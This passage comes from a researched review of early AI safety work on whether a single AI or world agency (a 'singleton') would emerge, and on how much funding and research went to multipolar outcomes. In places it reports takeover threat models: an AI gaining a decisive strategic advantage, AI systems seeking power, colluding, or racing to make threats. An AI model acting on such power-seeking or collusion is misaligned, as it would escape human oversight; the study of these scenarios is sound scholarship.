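2. Could that agency block every threat to its own position?

Both answers are yes for a world dictatorship with perfect surveillance and no for the United Nations, because the UN's strongest members can ignore it.

A treaty can fall anywhere between these two. Suppose ten equally strong states agree to limit AI development and to act together against violators. They could stop as many as four violators, because the other six would be stronger, but they could not stop six states that broke the treaty together. The treaty can block every threat only if no such majority can form, perhaps because inspectors would notice the preparations.

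Although nobody rules the ten states, the treaty could also count as a single agency, because it works much like the shared moral code that Bostrom counted as a possible singleton. On this wording, states that coordinate successfully can create a singleton even if each keeps its own government.

Bostrom wanted one term for every arrangement that can solve global coordination problems. Such a broad term helps in comparing possible futures, but it is much less useful for judging whether someone wanted central control. If solving these problems is enough to make an arrangement a singleton, then anyone who proposes a complete solution is seeking one by definition, whether they propose a peace treaty or a dictatorship.

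Bostrom's text supports a narrower reading of the term. He required the moral code to be detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, and he expected a singleton to control matters such as taxation and territory. Under the EA Forum's definition, humanity must similarly "behave roughly like a coherent agent". States that respect a common limit on AI while competing over trade, land and influence do not behave like one agent.

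### Plans to put one AI in charge

Some early writers clearly wanted a singleton. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who understands his goal will see that box A is the wrong one. The AI would make such inferences about everyone alive and act where people's wishes agreed.

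Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, so it was not a simple majority vote. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he had second thoughts about building these rules in from the start.

The plan was partly meant to keep people from fighting over the first AI's goals. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would want them to consult all of humanity instead of programming in their own beliefs, so he concluded that he should do the same. If rival groups accepted this argument, they would have less reason to race.

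The plan still begins with one AI that nobody can resist. The AI might set only a few background rules and leave people to run their own lives, and it would replace itself or shut down if humanity would want that. The result could therefore be a world of many powers. But Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80 percent of people turned out to have selfish wishes, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. As a possible safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

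Peterson and colleagues objected that plans like this make safety depend on philosophical questions that people have disputed for thousands of years. They described a takeover by a single AI as, at best, a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario. Citing Karl Popper, they argued that political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and began asking whether there had to be a single ruler.

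In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's plan was far beyond current or near-future science. He suggested building a less powerful system, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. This "AI Nanny" would have worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots, and would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything most people would firmly oppose, and within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI. Until then, humanity would decide what kind of superintelligence it wanted.

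Goertzel conceded that this would require a world government, "sort of". One party could install the AI without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments could install it together. In the second case, an agreement between separate states would produce a singleton.

Goertzel's argument for trusting the AI Nanny also depends on it being more powerful than any other system. The researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this mainly applies to systems competing with others of similar strength, whereas the AI Nanny would have no equals. The Nanny's 200-year limit would not restore a world of many powers, because its successor would be even more capable. In a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considered a version that would hold back superintelligence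 forever.

*Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry, reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who thought that making the AI Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a superintelligence that shares human values. If they were right, the proposal loses much of its appeal, since Goertzel preferred it largely because he thought it would be easier.

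Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) raises a broader doubt about whether anyone can unify power and thought in one stable agency, even on a single planet. If nobody can, these plans would fail because of threats from within, but Yudkowsky and Goertzel would still have been seeking a singleton.

### Bostrom's middle positions

Bostrom thought a good singleton was desirable, but some of his policy proposals did not require one. *Superintelligence 28*, another guide to his 2014 book, covers his case for international collaboration on AI. He wanted collaboration to start early, while nobody knows who will gain most from it, though few people take the subject seriously at that stage. He suggested that people could begin by endorsing a "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical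 ideals.

Either several rival developers or a single world project could follow this principle, so it does not favour a singleton. By contrast, the joint project that Bostrom discussed might need to be almost completely isolated from the outside world for security, and its members would together control a singleton if the project gained a decisive strategic advantage. Brundage commented that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will be easy to improve. If it is hard to improve, a joint project is less likely to gain that advantage.

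Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* came closer to recommending central control. It appeared in a journal in 2019, but he had written it as a working paper in 2018, which *弱势世界假设* (2018) translates into Chinese. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far.

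Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 such people. States could also cause such a disaster, for instance if a new weapon gave a large advantage to whoever struck first. He notes that a race to superintelligence could create similar pressure.

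Bostrom argued that protection against most such technologies would require policing that can stop almost any individual from preparing an attack, and global governance that can make states cooperate even when their vital security interests are at stake. To illustrate what the policing might involve, he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He doubted that states could safely wait until a danger was obvious, because decades of negotiation had failed to remove the nuclear threat that all sides recognised.

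Bostrom wrote that this governance could rest on "unilateral hegemonic strength or powerful multilateral institutions". A superpower that could impose its will on everyone else would be a singleton. A multilateral institution might not be, because Bostrom's argument only requires it to prevent disasters such as great-power wars and dangerous arms races, and states could still disagree about everything else. He also suggested designing the surveillance system to work only with the permission of several independent parties.

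Bostrom warned that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress, and he did not say whether the benefits outweighed this risk. The paper gives a reason to want stronger central powers but does not recommend a singleton overall.

### Armstrong on world government

Armstrong considered the same trade-off in *Singleton*, a plan for research on world government. He thought a single government would reduce most of the largest risks to humanity, but not the risk of a tyranny that used mass surveillance to make itself permanent, which would also be a catastrophe. He proposed calling a world government acceptable if it was at least as good as any developed democracy of the time, and estimating how likely it was to meet that standard.

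Armstrong found some hope in history. Dictatorships did not seem very stable to him, and Britain had installed many surveillance cameras without becoming repressive. But a world government would have no outside rivals, and he wondered whether the communist regimes of eastern Europe would have collapsed if their people had had nowhere to flee. He presented these as first impressions that historians and social scientists should test.

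In the comments, a defender of world government pointed out that many countries manage their forests well, while overfishing has devastated the seas that countries share. Someone replied that a government can give each logging company its own plot but can't divide up fish that way. The difference may therefore have less to do with the lack of a world government than it seems. Another commenter doubted that a world government would end conflicts between states, since they might become civil wars.

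One reader suggested a "non-sovereign singleton" that would deal only with the gravest risks. An organisation can have some of a singleton's powers without governing, as the medieval Catholic Church did when it collected about a tenth of peasants' incomes even while European states fought one another. If dangerous research were visible worldwide, foreign countries could help responsible people in any one country to stop it. The reader thought this was more likely to work among several powers than between two. Such an arrangement closely resembles a verified treaty, so a limited singleton differs little from strong cooperation.

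### Sorting the other proposals

The table applies the two questions to proposals from earlier sections. It uses the narrower reading, in which a singleton must act roughly like one agent.

| Proposal | One top agency? | Could it block every threat? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified treaty | Usually no | Usually no | States keep their own governments and armed forces, and can leave |
| Treaty enforced by the AI of a dominant power | Yes | Yes | The dominant power decides what counts as a violation, and nobody can resist it |
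| One machine built for several owners | Only if it controls everyone | Only if it is stronger than all outsiders | The owners share one system, but other parties may have their own |
| Mutual code-reading | No | No | Each agent decides for itself, and may still defect |
| Surrogate goals | No | No | Threats do less harm, but the rivals keep their own aims and powers |
| Law and markets | Not if enforcement is divided | Only if the enforcers always stay stronger than any challenger | Owners make their own decisions under shared rules |

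Whether a treaty would create a singleton depends on who enforces it. States that inspect one another, however intrusively, still have no common ruler. Shulman and Armstrong raised the possibility that one power would use its lead in AI to enforce the rules, which would give them one. If several leading powers shared that lead, they would form a singleton only if they reliably acted together. The treaty proposed in 2018, under which a United Nations agency would build the world's only AGI, could also end in a singleton, because its members would control that AGI.

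Mutual code-reading resembles Bostrom's moral code in one respect, although it seems the opposite of central control. FairBot cooperates with agents that provably cooperate with it, much as followers of the code favour one another. If every AI system adopted such a rule, none would gain by defecting against the others. But a rule for dealing with one opponent at a time doesn't give the whole world a common goal, so it doesn't meet Bostrom's further condition.

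The hardest case to classify is the defence network that Peterson and colleagues proposed against nanotechnology weapons. Although they opposed unitary rule, they wanted the network's many watchers to jointly hold "an effective monopoly of force". Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough that it could include this network. Unlike in a dictatorship, no watcher could use that force alone, provided the software was secure and the watchers did not collude.

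### Whether a lasting multipolar world needs a singleton

The best argument that coordination proposals amounted to seeking a singleton applies even to people who sincerely oppose central control. A world of many powers can last only if something stops each of them from conquering the others. An institution that can always do this must be stronger than any power or alliance that might challenge it. It must also decide what counts as a challenge, and nobody can overrule it. Such an institution is a singleton, so anyone who wants it to protect a multipolar world forever is seeking a singleton.

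However, stability may not require an institution. Suppose three powers are equally strong, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to win. Even two together could not conquer the third, so all three are safe although nobody rules them. Assadi lists a strong defensive advantage of this kind among the ways to escape harmful competition, separately from world government. If attackers needed only slightly more strength than defenders, any two of the powers could conquer the third, and the arrangement might not last. Nobody knows which case advanced AI will resemble.

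The argument also sets a very high standard by requiring permanent stability. A treaty that lasts 50 years and then fails is not a singleton, but it could still give people time to make AI safe.

A narrow agreement also differs in practice from the central control that critics fear. If states agree only to limit the most dangerous AI systems, people can still emigrate and countries can still try different forms of government, which a bad singleton could prevent. But inspectors could use their powers for other purposes. Bostrom calls a surveillance system that a future government could misuse in this way "turnkey totalitarianism".

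### How the answer changes the amount of mitigation work

Coherent extrapolated volition and the AI Nanny would both put a single AI in charge, so they are not mitigation work under either interpretation. Mutual code-reading and surrogate goals leave power divided under either interpretation, so research on them still counts if it meets the other conditions set out at the start.

The wide reading of "singleton" mainly affects treaties. It would exclude any proposal for a universal agreement that nobody could successfully break, and perhaps the defence network of Peterson and colleagues. On the narrower reading, a plan for inspections and sanctions is still within scope if the states remain independent. Hughes's inspection agencies, Tomasik's work on arms control and most of Dafoe's agenda are therefore included. Dafoe's strongest international body, with a monopoly on AI development, would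 still be a singleton if no member could challenge it.

The narrower reading of "singleton" is better for deciding which papers to count. Under the wide reading, a treaty would count as mitigation work while states could easily break it, but would stop counting once somebody found a way to enforce it. The choice affects few papers, since few people were writing about AI treaties before 2019. But those papers include much of the early work on how states could prevent an AI race, so the wide reading would leave a body of research mostly about software agents.

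## How much money and how many people the work had

Nobody kept accounts for research on a world of many AI systems, so any estimate of its size has to start from records of AI safety as a whole. The most useful early records are in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts by the researcher Sebastian Farquhar. He added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce the risk of superintelligent AI destroying humanity or its future. Where he could, he counted money in the year an organisation spent it rather than the year a donor promised it.

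### Spending from 2014 to 2017

In 2014, FHI and MIRI did almost all the work and spent $1.75 million between them. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. The table gives Farquhar's totals, along with the amounts for "AI strategy" from his itemised figures. This category covers research on how institutions and governments should handle advanced AI, and is the most likely to include work on several competing powers.

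| Year | All AI safety | AI strategy | Strategy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | $0.80m | 46% |
| 2015 | $3.28m | $0.93m | 28% |
| 2016 | $6.56m | $1.50m | 23% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | $2.14m | 20% |

Spending on strategy almost doubled between 2014 and 2016, but its share of the total halved because spending on technical research grew much faster. The Future of Life Institute had given grants to dozens of university projects, most of them technical, and companies had started hiring safety researchers. Farquhar suspected that strategy lagged because nobody had worked out how to train people for it.

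These figures are rough. The post reports that strategy budgets grew by about 20 percent in 2016, but the itemised figures imply about 60 percent. Farquhar called the 2017 numbers "a very loose guess".

### Two counts for 2016

The itemised figures support a low and a high estimate for 2016. The low estimate includes only projects whose titles suggest they dealt with several agents or several powers, and the high estimate includes everything labelled AI strategy.

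| Project | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, long-term strategy for humanity | – | $0.70m |
| Strategic AI Research Centre, run by FHI | – | $0.50m |
| University of Padua, ethics in collective decisions | $0.10m | – |
| Harvard, mechanism design for AI | $0.07m | $0.07m |
| University of Michigan, AI threats to the financial system | $0.07m | $0.07m |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, uncertainty in AI safety | – | $0.04m |
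| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | – | $0.04m |
| Stanford, transition to an AI economy | – | $0.03m |
| Yale, global politics of AI | $0.02m | $0.02m |
| University of Cambridge, self-policing AI agents | $0.02m | – |
| MIRI, forecasting project | – | $0.02m |
| Cornell, computational limits on AI | – | $0.01m |
| **Total** | **$0.28m** | **$1.50m** |
| **Share of all AI safety spending** | **4%** | **23%** |

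Mechanism design is the study of rules, such as the telephone auction in *Rules of Encounter*, under which self-interested agents behave well. Farquhar classed the Padua and Cambridge projects as technical research, so they are not in the broad count.

The money in the narrow count would have paid for about one researcher, and the money in the broad count for five or six, at $250,000 to $300,000 a year each. Farquhar assumed the higher figure for a safety researcher at a company, including computing and overheads. The lower figure comes from MIRI, the largest research group, which had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. A university could hire several doctoral students for the price of one company researcher, so more people may have been involved. But the whole field was small, and DeepMind's technical safety group, probably the second largest, had the equivalent of three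 or four full-time researchers, most of whom had joined at the end of the year.

### How far off the counts could be

Rounding has the least effect on these figures. Each amount is correct to the nearest $10,000, so the five projects in the narrow count could have spent between $255,000 and $305,000 in total, which is 4 or 5 percent of the field's spending.

The timing of the spending is less certain. Four of the five projects had Future of Life Institute grants. Farquhar assumed that every project with such a grant spent 37 percent of it in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. If those four had spent half their grants in 2016, the narrow count would be about $0.37 million, or 6 percent. The figure for the fifth project, at Yale, was a guess.

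The broad count is probably too high, mainly because of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI spent about £1.1 million in 2016, or roughly $1.4 million, and the itemised figures include $1.2 million of this as AI strategy. But FHI's *Annual Review 2016* lists AI strategy as one of four research areas, alongside technical AI safety, biotechnology safety and "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future. If AI strategy received a quarter of the $1.2 million, the broad count would fall from $1.5 million to $0.6 million, or 9 percent of the field. Some of what remained paid for forecasts and economic studies that had little to do with keeping the peace among several powers.

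The narrow count is probably too low. All of MIRI's main budget appears under technical research, although Critch was at MIRI when he published his 2016 proof that programs with limited resources can cooperate. If one of MIRI's seven fellows spent the year on questions like this, that would add $0.25 million and bring the narrow count to 8 percent. Christiano's attempt to make alignment practical in a competitive world would also fall under technical research, and no budget lists it separately from work that would help a single project just as much.

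The largest omission is research by people who did not think of themselves as working on AI safety. Farquhar left them out because their budgets were hard to find and the relevance of their work was hard to judge. His figure for DeepMind covers its safety team but not the researchers who studied social dilemmas by training agents to share apples or hunt in pairs. He also left out decades of university research on software agents. At $300,000 per researcher, one person working full time on social dilemmas at DeepMind would have cost more than all five projects in the narrow count combined.

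The 4 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much research existed that could help in a world of many AI systems. It better reflects how little the AI safety community itself set aside for the subject, but even that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### The Foundational Research Institute

Farquhar's figures also leave out FRI, the group that studied threats and surrogate goals. Its parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, budgeted 318,188 Swiss francs (about $320,000) for FRI in 2018, a third of its planned spending. The foundation intended the money to support five to nine full-time staff.

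Only some of them would have worked on conflict between AI systems. The 2018 plan lists six research areas, including population ethics, public attitudes to ethical questions, and cooperation across a hypothetical multiverse. Conflict is one of two questions listed under "worst-case AI safety". Part of the work on decision theory was also relevant.

Only four of FRI's roughly 30 publications from 2017 and 2018 were labelled as multi-agent work. If staff time and money were divided in the same proportion, FRI spent about 42,000 francs on the subject in 2018 and had roughly one person working on it. This rough estimate may be too low, because FRI did not publish everything. The Effective Altruism Foundation admitted at the end of 2018 that it had given too little priority to consolidating its internal research and publishing an agenda.

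FRI also shows why budgets are a poor guide to effort. Its 2018 budget was between 35,000 and 64,000 francs per post. The same staff would have cost between $1.5 million and $2.7 million at the rate Farquhar assumed for company researchers. Comparing budgets alone would therefore make FRI's research effort look about equal to that of one person at DeepMind.

For 2019 the foundation planned to spend $925,000 and employ 12 people. That budget also covers grants to outside researchers and fundraising for other charities, so it can't be compared directly with FRI's 2018 budget. The closest comparison is the foundation's whole 2018 budget excluding its separate project on wild animals, which was about 816,000 francs. The foundation therefore grew only slightly, but its priorities changed. It was handing over most of its community-building work to other groups, and it named preventing conflicts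 involving AI systems and understanding different approaches to alignment as the two areas where it particularly wanted to make progress.

### Larger grants from 2017

Soon after Farquhar's post, single grants became larger than the whole field's earlier budgets. Most came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017. The OpenAI grant was nearly three times what Farquhar had expected the entire field to spend that year.

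Neither grant was specifically for work on multipolar outcomes. OpenAI received general support, which it could use for any of its research. MIRI received its three-year grant in large part because a reviewer admired its theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Some of the money may still have helped the work described in earlier sections, since Critch, Christiano and Foerster's co-authors all had ties to one of the two organisations.

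In 2018 Open Philanthropy also awarded FHI $13.4 million over three years, largely for AI safety. According to Holden Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant that year was to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The *Timeline of AI safety* gives the amount as $55 million over five years. That is $11 million a year, slightly more than Farquhar's forecast of spending on all AI safety work in 2017.

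CSET studies how AI affects national security, which involves several states with different interests. It opened in 2019, so its research falls after the cut-off for mitigation work. Donors had started funding research on relations between powers by the end of 2018, but most of the results came later.

### Counting papers

The number of papers is a second measure, which does not depend on salaries. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, a yearly series of literature reviews for people deciding which AI safety groups to fund began in 2016. The table sorts the works listed in the first two reviews. The strict count covers works on how AI agents reason about, cooperate with or control one another, or on how one machine could serve several parties with different goals. The loose count adds works on races between developers and on making decisions for groups.

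| Review | Works listed | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67 | 2 (3%) | 5 (7%) |
| 2017 | 65 | 4 (6%) | 6 (9%) |

The strict count for 2016 includes two works, Critch's paper on programs with limited resources and a paper by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein on agents that learn to predict each other. Each agent has to consider the other's real strategy possible from the start, but that strategy depends on what the other agent considers possible. Their paper describes a class of agents that meet this requirement. The loose count adds Bostrom's paper on openness, a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum against describing AI development as an arms race, and a paper on machines that help groups make decisions.

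The strict count for 2017 includes Critch's two papers on machines with several owners, which present much the same theorem. It also includes a DeepMind paper on training a team of agents that share a single reward, which therefore doesn't address rival agents. The last paper is by the economist Joshua Gans, who argued that an AI might hold back from seizing power if doing so required building specialised agents it could not trust.

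These shares are close to the 4 percent in the narrow count of money, but the agreement is partly luck. The reviews include older works that the reviewer cited for background, such as Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for a single benevolent AI and Harsanyi's theorem. The 2017 list also omits LOLA, Leibo's games with apples and wolves, Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agents and Baumann's first post on surrogate goals. Adding these four would raise the strict count to 8 of 69, or 12 percent, but that corrects for only one kind of omission, since the list must also omit many works about a single AI. MIRI regarded several forum posts on how agents can stably model each other as a major achievement of 2017, but the reviewer did not assess them because MIRI had not written them up as papers.

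A count also gives every paper equal weight. The 2016 reviewer named five papers or pairs of papers as the most valuable of the year, and these included both works in the strict count, so research on interacting agents was rare but not obscure. The reviewer's list of neglected questions included how to combine the values of several people and how to stop a small group from using an early lead to gain undue influence, but it did not include conflict between AI systems.

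Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposed responses to AI risk and sorted them into three groups: actions by society, outside constraints on an AI's behaviour, and designs that make an AI safe from within. Work on multipolar outcomes falls into all three. A treaty is an action by society, a rival AI that reports misconduct is an outside constraint, and a surrogate goal is part of an AI's design. Counting the proposals in each group therefore could not show how many were meant for a world of many AI systems.

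*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, lists wars between AI systems among the risks that are "underexplored". It also lists computer viruses with limited AI abilities, so risks from having many powerful AI systems were not the only understudied ones.

### Growth since 2018

Excluding the grant to CSET, grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, about 46 times as much. If the CSET grant is spread evenly over the five years from 2019, governance funding was about $12.5 million in 2020 and $29.4 million in 2023, which is 2.4 times as much. Without CSET, funding grew about twelvefold over the same three years, so most of the apparent growth depends on how one counts that grant. These figures also cover more than work on relations between rival powers, because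 governance includes rules that a country might impose on its own companies.

Money specifically for cooperation between AI systems came in 2021, when the Cooperative AI Foundation started with a $15 million endowment. This was more than Farquhar's total for AI safety in any year from 2014 to 2017, and over 50 times the narrow count for 2016. But an endowment has to last for years, and if this one were spent evenly over ten, it would provide $1.5 million a year, about five times the narrow count.

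The rest of the field has grown too. The number of AI safety papers published each year rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, so work on many AI systems could have grown a great deal while its share of the field shrank. Some parts of that work are still very small. The Center on Long-Term Risk recently estimated 2.5 full-time posts for safe Pareto improvements, while FRI probably devoted about one post to all its multi-agent research in 2018.

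## Whether AI safety research neglected a world of many AI systems

Before 2019, the AI safety field spent only a small part of its effort on a world of many AI systems, but a field can have good reasons to focus elsewhere. Among those who say the field neglected this topic, some object to how little work there was, and others to the kind of work or the assumptions behind it.

### The 2017 exchange

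In 2017 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, posted an early, detailed criticism of AI safety research for neglecting a world of many AI systems. The critic suspected that the idea of superintelligence had become popular through an "availability cascade", in which an idea wins support because it is simple, vivid and already widely discussed. The critic accepted that one AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, but had seen little argument for expecting this by default. The critic argued that research tends to bring diminishing returns, which would make it hard for one system to pull far ahead.

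The critic also reasoned that if one agent could not get ahead of everyone else, three or four probably couldn't either, so superintelligence would either be widespread or not exist. This inference is weak, because nuclear weapons have been limited to a few states for decades.

According to the critic, only Hanson, Bostrom and the writer Andrés Gómez Emilsson seemed to have researched multi-agent outcomes, while FRI had given the subject "a general nod". University researchers who studied multi-agent systems worked on practical problems such as traffic networks. The public seemed no more interested. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had 319 Amazon reviews, and Hanson's *The Age of Em* had 30. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Bostrom's book had been on sale for about two years longer and also has a chapter on multipolar outcomes.

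Christiano replied in the comments that he found it strange to contrast superintelligence with multi-agent outcomes, because he thought the default expectation was a world full of superintelligent systems. He considered a single dominant system unlikely, but denied that this weakened the case for alignment research. He argued that people need AI that does what they want whether or not it has rivals, and that competition makes the work more urgent, since without it everyone could take their time. In his view, a multipolar world mainly raises the standard, because aligned AI must compete closely with unaligned AI, or society will need new institutions to avoid trouble.

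Christiano also expected people to get better at making and enforcing deals, and offered to bet that conflict would become less intense in the long run. He granted that some projects to improve coordination might do more good than alignment research.

The critic answered that arms races do not end just because both sides understand how much damage a war would do, and Christiano accepted this. The critic also argued that technology improves hiding as well as monitoring, since cyberweapons are harder to watch now than missiles were in the 1970s, and states can easily conceal their intentions. Christiano thought the effects were less evenly balanced, and gave automated arms inspections as an example of how technology could help.

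Their main disagreement was about institutions. Christiano asked which multi-agent dynamics would change the technical task. The critic replied that factions with good intentions still fight out of fear or ruin shared resources, so nobody can predict the long-term future from the values of individual AI systems. A world of many systems would be stable only with strong institutions or some other basis for cooperation. These institutions would in effect be singletons, so people might have to get them right the first time, and correcting them might be harder than correcting an AI. Mistakes in designing the AI systems would be less serious, because if none could take over, developers could build many prototypes and discard the bad ones. That would make much of MIRI's traditional research less useful.

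The prisoner's dilemma supports the critic on the main point, since two perfectly aligned systems can still both defect on behalf of their owners. But good institutions would do little for people whose own AI systems were working against them. Both could be largely right, because Christiano was mostly discussing what technical researchers should do, while the critic was discussing everything that determines how the future goes.

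### From complaint to research programme

Later critics were more specific about what was missing. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories draw attention to the immediate cause of the harm, such as a faulty system or a malicious user, and away from the competition that made the harm likely.

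Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched those brakes off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Better detection software would not have solved this problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for a "structural perspective", which looks at how AI changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the way people build AI.

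Three agendas published in 2020 proposed research to fill the gap. Clifton wrote about failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, or between people who use them. He observed that long-term safety researchers often imagined AI systems with broad goals of their own, but that people using powerful but narrow tools could also end up in a catastrophic conflict.

One danger on Clifton's list was a "commitment race". In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to visibly throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. AI systems might similarly rush to bind themselves to threats. Transparency could reduce this danger, because a closely watched country cannot secretly build a doomsday device. It could also increase it, because a commitment only works if the other side can see it. Clifton did not assume that a multipolar world was desirable. He thought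 a single dominant actor looked safer from conflict at first sight, though research on international relations suggested the answer was less simple.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, classified research by how many people and AI systems it involves. They found that most technical safety research concerned one AI and one person or unified institution. They expected an arrangement with only one of each to be short-lived, because outsiders would want a share of control over a powerful system and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also sell copies, and rivals could build their own versions.

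People might manage a world of many AI systems without new technical tools. Governments agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But competing trading programs produced the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010. Critch and Krueger did not predict which precedent AI would follow, but they recommended working out technical solutions before the world became unstable enough to need them.

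One of their proposals applies program equilibrium to people. They wanted researchers to look for economic and social roles in which nobody would gain much by replacing a human with an AI. Humans start at a disadvantage in games that depend on trust, because they cannot show others their thoughts the way programs can show their code.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and colleagues mostly at DeepMind, distinguishes the "vertical" coordination problem of making an AI serve the person in charge of it from the "horizontal" problem of how several parties, each with preferences that count, can work together. It argues that alignment researchers gave relatively little priority to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. It proposes a field devoted to these problems and to the institutions that could help solve them.

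Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) made the charge most bluntly in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, calling these risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They described how AI agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced their work, adds that most research and policy discussion concerns single agents or less advanced AI. The foundation exists to promote research on cooperation, so it has an interest in describing the subject as neglected, but the counts of money and papers also suggest that it was neglected before 2019.

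In January 2026 Beren Millidge wrote that until recently most discussion of AI had assumed a single system would end up in control. Millidge thought this assumption was strongest in the field's early days and again when OpenAI was years ahead of its competitors.

### Five claims in one

The neglect charge combines five claims, which need different evidence:

1. No research on a world of many AI systems existed.
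2. Such research was a small share of work on AI safety.
3. It was the wrong kind of research.
4. It had little influence.
5. Researchers neglected the subject because they pictured one all-powerful AI.

Such research did exist, and few critics have said there was none, but the 2017 list of three researchers was much too short. By then Shulman had written about arms control, Tomasik about compromise between rival AI projects, and Yudkowsky about unfair offers. Barasz and colleagues, and later Critch, had also published proofs about cooperating programs. Several of these researchers worked at MIRI, which the critic listed among the groups working on reliable, friendly AI. One of the three parts of Dafoe's 2018 agenda covered politics among companies, governments, researchers and the public.

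The evidence that the subject made up a small share of AI safety research is much better. It accounted for 4 to 23 percent of AI safety spending in 2016 and 3 to 12 percent of the papers in two yearly reviews, depending on what one counts. However, work on single systems was scarce too. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch scored ten research areas for how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020, on a scale where 10 meant most neglected. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

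| Research area | Simplest setting it applies to | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training several agents together | Several AI systems | 5 | 4 |
| Holding developers and systems accountable | Several people, several AI systems | 8 | 7 |
| Learning what a person prefers | One person, one AI | 5 | 1 |
| Understanding how AI systems work internally | One person, one AI | 8 | 6 |
| Theory of rational agents | One AI | 9 | 8 |

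By Critch's scores, the two areas that involve several AI systems were no more neglected in 2015 than some areas that involve only one. By 2020 a gap had opened, mainly because many more researchers had begun studying how AI can learn a person's preferences. The most neglected area in both years was the theory of rational agents, which Critch classed as involving a single AI although it includes game theory.

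Whether researchers did the wrong kind of work depends on the field. Critch and Krueger reviewed five technical AI safety research agendas published between 2014 and 2018. Four did not directly discuss AI systems that serve several parties, and the fifth touched on the problem in a section on law and ethics. Most mitigation work dealt with conflict between only two agents or a few states. Collusion received much less attention, although Miller and Drexler had discussed it in 1988.

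Very large numbers of AI systems create another problem that studies of two agents miss. Critch calculated that people must be about 99.99994 percent sure that each of a million AI operations will avoid a disaster to be just 55 percent sure that all of them will. A flaw too rare to appear in a test of two interacting systems could be almost certain to appear somewhere in a whole economy.

Machine learning researchers had a different bias, toward games of pure conflict. They did study interacting agents, but their most famous results were in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* compares the multi-agent research cited by papers in different fields. In machine learning, about 10 to 15 percent of these citations were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics and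 4 percent in other multi-agent research. The analysis relied on keywords, so the percentages are rough. Machine learning researchers seem to have given conflict more attention than the other fields did, but the percentages don't show that they ignored cooperation.

The early work influenced later researchers far more than it influenced AI developers. Clifton's agenda draws on Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, Baumann's surrogate goals, Foerster's learning agents and Dafoe's questions about governance. Clifton, Foerster, Leibo, Hughes and Oesterheld are among the 44 people who wrote the 2025 report. But in that report, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers still build and test their systems in isolation, even though those systems will soon interact. Critch's framework for machines with several owners attracted no lab that he knew of, and OpenAI moved away from its founders' case for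 many competing AI systems.

### What else could explain the small share

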